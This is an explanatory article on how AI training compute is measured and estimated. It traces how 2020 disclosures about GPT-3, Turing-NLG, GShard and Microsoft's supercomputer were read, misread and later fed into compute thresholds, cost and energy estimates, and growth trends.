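# How public statements about model scale in 2020 shaped later compute governance

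## What do parameters, GPUs and training compute measure?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Several governments now use it to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls training compute the best proxy available before a model's release. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

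Thresholds of this kind are part of compute governance, the use of computing power (chips, data centres or training totals) to oversee AI. In 2020 Microsoft, OpenAI and Google published unusually exact figures for their largest systems, and within about five years lawmakers and officials had set thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. This sequence suggests that the figures influenced the thresholds, but does not prove it. OpenAI staff had already estimated the training compute of well-known systems in a 2018 post, *AI and Compute*, so the practice of counting operations predates the 2020 figures.

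### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers. Each number is a parameter, and training sets its value. When people talk about a model's size, they usually mean its parameter count. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word. A count of training tokens measures how much text the model processes, including repeats, so it can differ considerably from the size of the collection. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

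A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A total in FLOP measures how much computation was done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Papers from 2020 often gave totals in petaflop/s-days, a unit that can be mistaken for a speed. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

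Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in a single instruction. Chip makers count this as two FLOP, and so does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems. Some measuring tools count it as one, which halves the total.

### Counting the operations

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Training compute then follows from two counts:

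C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 floating-point operations per parameter for each token, which is where the 6 comes from.

In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token from the text so far. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a sum, which makes two operations. The training program then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers to find where the error came from. At each layer, this backward pass needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the program needs to continue to the layer before. The other finds how the error would change if the parameters changed, which determines the direction in which to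 adjust them. Together these calculations add four operations per parameter, and *MoRE* (2026), a recent paper on model design, still itemises the total as 2 + 2 + 2. Adjusting the parameters adds little to the total, because the program does it only once per batch of tokens, and GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million.

For GPT-3 the sum is:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion gives a training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the totals Brown and colleagues reported.

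The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. The compute this step needs grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Brown and colleagues judged that it typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models they compared, and a formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives about 1.4% for a model of GPT-3's dimensions. The rule has held up at much larger scale. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

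### Working from chips and time

Someone who does not know the token count can start from the machines. Developers train large models on GPUs, chips that do a great many multiplications at once, and the total is:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

A GPU count means little without the chip model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format. For Nvidia's current GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a peak of 2,500 trillion. At full speed, a single V100 would need about 80 years to perform GPT-3's training operations, and a single GB200 would need about four. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and typically doubles each time the format's size is halved. The headline figure for the GB200 assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, and the speed is half as great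 without it.

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. It falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for one another, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a GPU held up by its memory can still register as busy while its utilisation in this sense drops. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, a threefold spread that carries over into any estimate made without the real figure. Utilisation can also be low on newer chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running and 18% once the warm-up after restarts is included.

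Epoch AI estimates the training compute of an image model that OpenAI described as having taken roughly 2,500 V100-days. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Such estimates can also be wrong when the reported duration includes downtime. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) describes how Meta spent three months training a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, which would have taken about 33 days without crashes and restarts. An outsider who used three months and an ordinary utilisation figure would overestimate the compute almost threefold.

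The two methods require information held by different parties. Counting operations requires the architecture and the number of training tokens, which the developer knows and may regard as trade secrets. The hardware method requires the number and type of chips, the duration of training and the utilisation. A cloud company that rents out the machines knows much of this, and outsiders can sometimes work out the rest.

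Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues recommend different methods, though I don't think they disagree much. Epoch AI recommends counting operations wherever possible, since utilisation is hard to guess. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it reveals less about a developer's techniques and works with any technique, although it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip.

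A developer under a legal duty can measure utilisation, which outsiders have to guess. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30%. When Epoch AI applied both methods to the same models, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### Why a parameter count can mislead

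Parameter count is the figure that companies have advertised most readily, but on its own it is a poor guide to training compute, even for dense models. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, and comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, had 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion but took more compute to train, 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

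Sparse models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the compute per token depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. The most common kind is the mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model in which each token uses four of 128 experts. Different tokens go to different experts, so training still sets all the parameters.

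*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues, has figures for both kinds of model from the period:

| Model | Parameters | Share used on each token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (sparse) | 1,500 billion | 0.10% | 8.22 × 10^22 |
| GShard-600B (sparse) | 600 billion | 0.25% | 1.33 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 100% | 3.14 × 10^23 |
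| Meena (dense) | 2.6 billion | 100% | 1.12 × 10^23 |

GShard-600B, a translation model, had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a twenty-fourth of the training compute. Meena, the smallest model in the table, used more compute than either of the sparse models. The rule of six still works for sparse models if P stands for active parameters. Using all 600 billion of GShard's parameters would overstate its compute by a factor of 400. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) also counts active parameters for the forward pass, at two operations each.

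### The scaling law

Operation counts would interest few people outside engineering if they had no bearing on what a model can do. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported a strikingly regular connection. They trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss, a penalty that falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the same quantity on a different scale.) The loss followed a power law: each time the scale of training grew by a given factor, the loss fell by a given percentage. For compute spent in the most efficient way, the law was:

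L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Similar laws held for data and for parameters, where a doubling lowered the loss by 5%. The model's shape, meaning the number and width of its layers, made little difference.

The returns therefore diminish predictably, so a laboratory could work out in advance how much a larger budget would improve its model. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger but use only twice the data. *Chinchilla*'s developers later shifted that balance towards data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces large models such as GPT-3 to Kaplan and colleagues' advice, and the GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that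 a giant language model would keep improving. With GPT-3, the trend continued through another hundredfold increase in compute, with only slight departures from the curve.

The law predicts average error in guessing the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks, and they warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide abrupt changes in capability. Brown and colleagues partly answered the question by showing that GPT-3 improved on a broad range of tasks but still did poorly on some, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Kaplan and colleagues also had no theory of why their laws held. They calculated that the trends would have to fail by around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's total, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Forecasting danger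 from the curve meant inferring capability from loss, and then danger from capability.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

Anyone drafting a rule on computing power must choose what to count. A rule on chips can limit the speed of each device, measured in FLOP/s, and officials can apply the limit at the point of sale, before anyone knows how the buyer will use the hardware. A rule on clusters counts the combined speed of many chips joined by a fast network, which indicates what the owner could train in a given time. A rule on training runs counts the total FLOP used to train a particular model, as the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 does.

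The compute used to train a model depends on training time and utilisation as well as the number of GPUs. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in July 2024, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could repeat GPT-3's training in a little over two hours and pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. It could also be used for those three days to answer users' questions or run hundreds of small experiments, without any single model coming near 10^25 FLOP. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 2,000 such chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in just under five months, but a rule that counted only the largest clusters would miss it.

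## What did companies say about model scale in 2020, and what did they leave out?

In May 2020, Microsoft described a computing cluster, and nine days later OpenAI described the GPT-3 training run. Later writers combined the two descriptions and claimed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs, which neither company had stated that spring. Microsoft had also announced a large model in February, and Google announced one in June. The companies wrote these four documents for different audiences and chose different things to count.

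### Turing-NLG

In February 2020, Microsoft presented Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, as the largest model anyone had published. The announcement, *Turing-NLG*, was a post on the company's research blog, and much of it is written for people who build such models. The model generated the summary at the top of the post.

Microsoft offered only a private demo to a small group of academics, so outsiders could not inspect the model, but they could check the parameter count against the dimensions Microsoft gave. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, with 4 × width² in the attention step and 8 × width² in the two larger matrices that follow it. Microsoft gave 78 layers with a width of 4,256, which comes to 16.95 billion parameters. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, adds a little more.

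Readers could also calculate the training compute, which Microsoft did not state. Training ran for 300,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 157 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-3's total.

The post is specific about hardware because it was partly an advertisement for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for splitting a large model across many chips. Microsoft wrote that with DeepSpeed, 256 Nvidia V100 GPUs could handle a batch size that would otherwise have taken 1,024. Nvidia's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*, published the same day, gives the same total, with 16 servers of 16 V100s each. Neither company said how many days the training took or what it cost. Microsoft said DeepSpeed had cut the training time by a factor of three, but didn't give the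 time before or after.

### The supercomputer announced at Build

Microsoft announced OpenAI's supercomputer on 19 May at Build, its annual developer conference, and described it in a news feature by Jennifer Langston. The machine had more than 285,000 CPU cores and 10,000 GPUs, with a 400-gigabit-per-second network link for each GPU server. Microsoft built it with OpenAI, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and hosted it in Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft said it was one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

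The intended readers were developers and potential Azure customers. Langston described a parameter as "loosely equivalent to a synaptic connection in the brain". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technical officer, compared the supercomputer to a Formula 1 car whose innovations later reach ordinary cars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that larger systems were important for training more powerful models, but he gave no figures.

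Nobody could calculate the machine's speed from these numbers, because Microsoft did not name the type of GPU. It gave the network speed for each server but not the number of GPUs in a server, so the bandwidth per GPU was also unknown. The GPU count is a round number, and it is unclear whether "more than" applies to the GPUs or only to the CPU cores.

The claimed rank was not much help either. It referred to the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by their measured speed in solving a large set of equations. The test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training relies mostly on shorter formats. A V100's peak speed in the 16-bit format is about 16 times its 64-bit peak. The top five also covered a wide range of speeds. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) estimated that the new system fell between a University of Texas machine at 38 petaflop/s and the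 US government's Summit at 200 petaflop/s, and guessed that it ranked around fourth or fifth.

When The Register also asked for the missing details, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company could not provide the benchmark speed and had "no information to share" on the types of chip. OpenAI had nothing to add. The Register later updated its article to say, citing industry sources, that the machine used V100s and AMD processors. Microsoft also did not answer TechRadar's question about the processors for *Is AMD inside Microsoft’s new OpenAI supercomputer?*, and some readers took a tweet from AMD as a hint that the machine used its chips.

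Microsoft did not say which OpenAI models the machine had trained or would train. It gave the size of only one model, its own Turing-NLG, which it now described as the largest "publicly available" language model in the world. That description overstated access to the model, which was in a private demo, though Microsoft promised to begin releasing its Turing models as open source.

### The GPT-3 paper

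OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May. Brown and colleagues wrote it for other researchers, and most of it covers how well the model did on tests. The abstract gives the parameter count as 175 billion, ten times that of the previous largest non-sparse language model, Turing-NLG. An appendix lists the training compute on page 46. The main text includes a chart of it and, in a passage on energy, the phrase "several thousand petaflop/s-days".

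In the appendix, OpenAI was unusually open about its method. The appendix is mainly a table of 17 models, with columns for parameters, training tokens, operations per parameter, and the share of parameters active on each token. Nine of the models came from Google or Facebook, so OpenAI was publishing estimates of its competitors' training compute as well as its own. For Google's T5 models, Brown and colleagues halved the usual operations per parameter, because only half of a T5 model's parameters are active on each token.

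The table also shows that a model's size alone doesn't determine how much compute its training takes. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took 55 petaflop/s-days to train, while Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, took 49. Brown and colleagues noted this themselves and explained that they had trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

Brown and colleagues described their training compute totals as approximate, including the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for the full GPT-3. They calculated the totals from the numbers of parameters and tokens rather than measuring the work the chips did, and they left out attention. The total for the full GPT-3 covers only the final training run of the largest model. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 in the same table add up to about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14% more. The paper gives no figure for abandoned runs and experiments.

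The parameter count for the largest model is also inconsistent. It is 175 billion in the abstract and 174.6 billion in the appendix, a difference due to rounding. But it is 200 billion in two other passages, one about submitting results to a test server and one about an experiment with news articles. The model's 96 layers, with a width of 12,288, come to about 174 billion parameters, which confirms the lower figure.

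In the paper's only substantive sentence on hardware, Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained all the models on V100 GPUs, on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". They said they divided the model among GPUs both by layer and within layers, but not how many GPUs they used, how long the training took or what it cost.

Brown and colleagues mention the cost of training only to explain why they didn't retrain the model after finding that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. They did give figures for much smaller expenses. Generating 100 pages of text used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity, and each participant in the news-article experiment received $12.

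The figures often quoted for training GPT-3, $4.6 million and 355 years on a single chip, come from Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU rental company Lambda, not from OpenAI. OpenAI later measured the speed and power draw of its V100s and the overhead of the data centre, and *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* included those measurements in 2021.

### GShard

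At the end of June, Google researchers described a translation model with more than 600 billion parameters. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) mainly presents software of the same name, which lets engineers write a model as if for one enormous device and then splits the work among thousands. The researchers used the model, which translated 100 languages into English, to show that the software worked.

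The model was a mixture of experts, with experts in every other layer and at most two of them processing each token. Lepikhin and colleagues found that increasing the parameter count 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, increased training compute only 3.6-fold.

Lepikhin and colleagues measured training compute in core-years on the TPU v3, a chip that Google designs for AI. Their 600-billion-parameter model took 22 core-years. Their best dense model was about 260 times smaller, at 2.3 billion parameters, but took 235.5 core-years, more than ten times as much.

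GShard calls the same 2,048 units "accelerators" in its abstract, "devices" in its introduction and "cores" in a caption. Only "cores" fits the arithmetic, since 2,048 cores running for four days make 22.4 core-years. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so the run used 1,024 chips, half as many as the abstract suggests. The abstract also omits the share of parameters that each token uses, which readers need to compare GShard's 600 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion.

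| Figure | Source | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion parameters | Microsoft, research blog, February | Rounded; layers and width agree with it | Duration and price of training |
| 10,000 GPUs | Microsoft, news feature, May | Round number | GPU type, measured speed, model trained |
| 175 billion parameters | Brown and colleagues, abstract, May | 174.6 billion in the appendix | None; the architecture is given in full |
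| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Brown and colleagues, appendix, May | Calculated to three digits, without attention | Number of GPUs, duration, price, trial runs |
| 600 billion parameters | Lepikhin and colleagues, abstract, June | A minimum ("beyond 600 billion") | Share of parameters used on each token |
| 22 TPU core-years | Lepikhin and colleagues, figure caption, June | Two digits | Needs the achieved speed to give FLOP |

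### From a 10,000-GPU cluster to a 10,000-GPU training run

The first reports on the supercomputer could not have mentioned GPT-3, because OpenAI had not yet announced it. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020) and Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Supercomputer Announced at Build Among World's Top 5* repeated Microsoft's numbers without linking them to a particular OpenAI model. VentureBeat listed systems from Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook, along with OpenAI's GPT-2, as examples of the large models such a machine might train.

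The two sets of figures appeared together almost as soon as the GPT-3 paper was out. Nvidia's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model* quotes the sentence about V100s on part of a Microsoft cluster and, two short paragraphs later, Microsoft's sentence about 10,000 GPUs. Nvidia kept the words "part of" and did not claim that GPT-3's training had used all 10,000, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that it had.

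When Microsoft (2020) announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September, it mentioned the supercomputer it had unveiled in May and said that GPT-3 "is trained on Azure's AI supercomputer". *Microsoft supercomputers*, a web page that collects the company's public statements, quotes Microsoft executives Kevin Scott and Mark Russinovich saying at Build 2024 that the first supercomputer built for OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Russinovich also said it had 10,000 V100s, four years after the company had declined to name the chip. He described where it would have ranked if Microsoft had submitted it to the TOP500, so no official score supported the company's claim that it was in the top five.

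The link between the machine and the model is therefore solid, but the statements of 2020 do not establish how many GPUs the training run used. "Part of" a cluster could mean a few hundred of its GPUs or nearly all of them. The total number of operations in the GPT-3 paper does not settle the question, because a few chips running for a long time can perform as many operations as many chips running for a short time. In July 2020, *Carbontracker*, a paper on the energy used in training, converted that total into about 310 GPUs running for 90 days, assuming the fastest version of the V100 working at full speed throughout. On the same assumptions, 10,000 GPUs would have finished in under three days.

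Later accounts tended to omit the distinction. The Teeming Brain (2021), a blog, quotes a New Yorker article in which Stephen Marche introduced GPT-3 and then immediately described the supercomputer and its ten thousand GPUs. Marche also wrote that Microsoft claimed more than 23,000 teraflops, although the company had told The Register that it could not give a speed. The figure is close to the official score of the machine then fifth on the TOP500, so somebody probably reasoned that a top-five computer must be at least that fast.

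*Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, repeats the claim that GPT-3 was trained on a cluster of 10,000 V100s. It cites the GPT-3 paper, which does not give that number. The review then calculates the training time by dividing the total operations by the combined speed of all 10,000 chips, which assumes that the run used the whole cluster.

The same number was later applied to other models. In January 2023 Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, told investors that ChatGPT's training had used 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Fierce Electronics' *ChatGPT runs 10K Nvidia training GPUs with potential for thousands more*. Other counts were circulating by then. Digital Trends reported an estimate from the market research firm TrendForce that OpenAI's GPT model had needed 20,000 graphics cards in 2020. TrendForce based its calculations on Nvidia's A100, a newer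 chip than the V100 that OpenAI named in the paper.

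## How accurate were the early estimates?

OpenAI's count of the operations used to train GPT-3 proved more accurate than any estimate outsiders derived from it. Estimates of cost and energy varied several-fold, depending on what people assumed about chip speed, prices and electricity. Forecasts of parameter counts were wrong, and by 2022 researchers had good reason to stop using parameter counts to measure scale.

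### What did it cost to train GPT-3?

Six days after the GPT-3 paper came out, Li priced the training run at $4.6 million in the post for Lambda. The calculation starts from OpenAI's total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and assumes that a single V100 performs 28 trillion operations per second:

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (28 × 10^12) = 1.12 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 355 years

Li then used a price of $1.50 an hour, the lowest rate available to customers who reserved the chip for three years. At that rate, 355 years of use costs about $4.66 million.

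The assumed speed, 28 trillion operations per second, is less than a quarter of the V100's 16-bit peak. Li got it by doubling the chip's 32-bit peak of 14 trillion. The 16-bit peak depends on special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and Li expected real training to gain far less from them than the chip's specifications suggested. Li called 28 trillion a theoretical speed, but it was in effect an estimate of the real one, and it was close to the 24.6 trillion that OpenAI later measured. At the measured speed, the run takes 405 GPU-years and costs $5.3 million, about 14% more than Li's estimate.

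Li's $4.6 million figure estimates what an outside customer would have paid to rent chips for one successful run. OpenAI used a machine that Microsoft had built for it, on terms that neither company published. The estimate, which Li specified was for "a single training run", excludes salaries, data, failed runs, experiments and the seven smaller versions of GPT-3.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats cloud prices as an upper limit on what a developer pays for a training run, because they include the seller's profit. It instead spreads the purchase price of the chips over two years of use, assumes 35% utilisation, and warns that true costs could be several times larger or smaller. Nobody has a reliable multiplier for estimating the cost of a whole research programme from the cost of its final run. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network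 Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) mentions one project in which exploratory work took about as much computing as the final training, but that project was a search for image models.

### How much energy did it use?

Patterson and colleagues had better inputs than Li because OpenAI supplied several of them. OpenAI told them that each V100 ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s and drew 330 watts, including its share of the server's power, and that cooling and other overheads added 10%. They concluded that 10,000 V100s had trained GPT-3 in 14.8 days, using 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitting the equivalent of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

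Multiplying the chips, speed and time gives OpenAI's published total, apart from rounding:

10,000 × (24.6 × 10^12) × (14.8 × 86,400) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The agreement between Patterson and colleagues' figures and OpenAI's total is circular. They took the figure of 10,000 chips from Nvidia's announcement about GPT-3, which only suggested that number, and divided OpenAI's total by the chips' combined speed to get 14.8 days. Any other chip count would have matched the total equally well, with a different number of days. A 90-day run, for example, would have needed about 1,640 GPUs at the measured speed, compared with *Carbontracker*'s 310 at full speed.

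Patterson and colleagues pointed out that the number of chips did not affect their energy estimate. If each GPU performs 24.6 trillion operations per second, training GPT-3 takes 3.55 million GPU-hours, however many GPUs share the work. Multiplying those hours by 0.33 kilowatts per GPU and by 1.10 for overheads gives 1,287 megawatt-hours. Because this figure combines OpenAI's measurements with its published total of training operations, it is much more reliable than the chip count or the duration.

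The emissions figure is weaker because Patterson and colleagues didn't have the carbon intensity of the electricity that supplied Microsoft's data centre, so they used the US average of 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The grids that supplied the Google models in the same study ranged from 0.201 in North Carolina to 0.545 in Taiwan, which would put GPT-3's emissions between 259 and 701 tonnes. *Astronomia ex machina* gives about 400 tonnes, but it uses the same US average, so it can't be used to check this assumption.

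OpenAI's measurements made a large difference to the estimate. An outsider using the V100's advertised speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, its rated power of 300 watts and the 59% average overhead of American data centres would have arrived at 333 megawatt-hours, about a quarter of the better estimate. The gap is almost entirely due to real chips running far below their peak speed.

Mistakes about the training method can cause even larger errors. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that an automated search for a better translation model at Google emitted 284 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues, who included the people behind the search, put it at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-size models on large batches of text, but Google had used a smaller model and batches an eighth of the size. This mistake inflated the estimate by a factor of 18.7,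 and Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the rest of the difference. Google had an interest in the lower number, but the main correction relies on settings in the original paper on the search, which Patterson and colleagues conceded were scattered across several sections.

### The same model on newer chips

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, tested how fast a model of GPT-3's size could train on the A100, Nvidia's successor to the V100. Most of them worked at Nvidia, and Megatron-LM is the company's software for dividing a model among many chips. With 1,024 A100s, they measured 140 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 45% of the peak. They did not train the model to the end, but calculated how long that would take:

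8 × (300 × 10^9 tokens) × (175 × 10^9 parameters) ÷ (1,024 × 140 × 10^12) = 2.93 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 34 days

The formula uses 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual 6. The extra two come from repeating the forward pass, because the software saves memory by discarding most of the intermediate results and computing them again for the backward pass. The chips therefore perform 4.2 × 10^23 operations, although the training itself needs only 3.15 × 10^23. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time would overestimate this run's training compute by a third.

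The V100 figures have the same uncertainty, because Patterson and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's 24.6 trillion included repeated operations. If it did, GPT-3 used up to a third more GPU time and energy than they calculated.

Narayanan and colleagues provide a partial check on OpenAI's total. Their fuller formula, which counts attention and the output layer, adds about 3% for a model of GPT-3's dimensions. It still depends on the parameter and token counts that OpenAI published, and no outsider has measured the original run, but OpenAI's method is sound and its omissions are small.

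Training time depended heavily on software. On 1,536 A100s, Megatron-LM reached 141 trillion FLOP/s per chip and would have needed 23 days to train the model. A rival method, used without splitting the model's layers among chips, reached 44 trillion and would have needed 74 days. An outsider who knew the model and the number and type of chips could still have misjudged the training time by a factor of three.

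Prices add another source of error. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), priced GPT-3's training at only $1.65 million. They had assumed Google's TPUs running constantly at their maximum speed, and they thought Li's estimate was probably closer to the truth. They also listed Google Cloud's hourly prices for Nvidia chips, which make it possible to price the same training run in several ways:

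| Chip and basis | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price per hour | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, Li's assumptions | 28 | $1.50 | $4.7 million |
| V100, OpenAI's measured speed | 24.6 | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| V100, measured speed, Google Cloud price | 24.6 | $2.48 | $8.8 million |
| A100, speed from Narayanan and colleagues | 140, including repeated work | $2.94 | $2.4 million |

### Did training compute keep growing as fast?

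OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* covers systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Over that period, the training compute of the largest systems grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI counted operations where papers gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated compute from GPU time, assuming about one-third utilisation. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for growth on this scale. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

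Projecting OpenAI's trend line for training compute forward was riskier. OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. According to Lohn and Musser, the line implied a model of 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day GPT-3 was released, more than five times the 3,640 that GPT-3 actually used. By the end of 2021, it implied just over a million petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

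Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI described it. Compute for the largest runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. To stay on the old trend, an experiment would have needed around 100 times GPT-3's compute.

Whether the trend seemed to be continuing could depend on how someone read a single blog post. DeepMind's post described the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, in terms that were hard to interpret. One reader calculated 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov, working from a later journal article, calculated 2.0 × 10^23. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold several of them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22,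 a fortieth of the first estimate.

A few weeks later, Patterson and colleagues published Google's own measurements, which can be used to check two of Lyzhov's other estimates. For Meena, Lyzhov estimated 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Google measured 1.12 × 10^23, a reasonable match. For GShard-600B, Lyzhov estimated 2.4 × 10^21 and Google measured 1.33 × 10^22. Most of that gap comes from an arithmetic error, since Lyzhov's inputs multiply out to 2.4 × 10^22. The same error affects the estimate for GShard's dense rival, which should have been ten times higher, at 2.6 × 10^23. But the corrected figure is still below GPT-3's and far from the old trend line, so Lyzhov's conclusion stands.

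*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation for the conflicting results. It covered 123 notable systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found two trends. Compute for most models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies had trained far larger models, and compute for those had doubled every 9.9 months. OpenAI had drawn one line through both groups, so the jump from ordinary to very large models looked like faster growth.

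This explanation is plausible but rests partly on judgement. Sevilla and colleagues said they chose the models in the large-scale group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. The group had only 16 models, and the uncertainty range for its doubling time was 7.7 to 17.1 months. They cautioned that the group's apparently slower growth might be noise.

Later models provide a test. The large-scale trend stood at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. From there, doubling every 3.4 months would have led to a model of 10^26 FLOP around the start of 2024, doubling every 5.7 months in the first half of 2025, and doubling every 9.9 months in late 2027. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Growth at the frontier was therefore much closer to the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues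 had found for ordinary models. The slowdown they saw among the largest models was probably noise, or at most a pause.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a range of four to six times. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's total.

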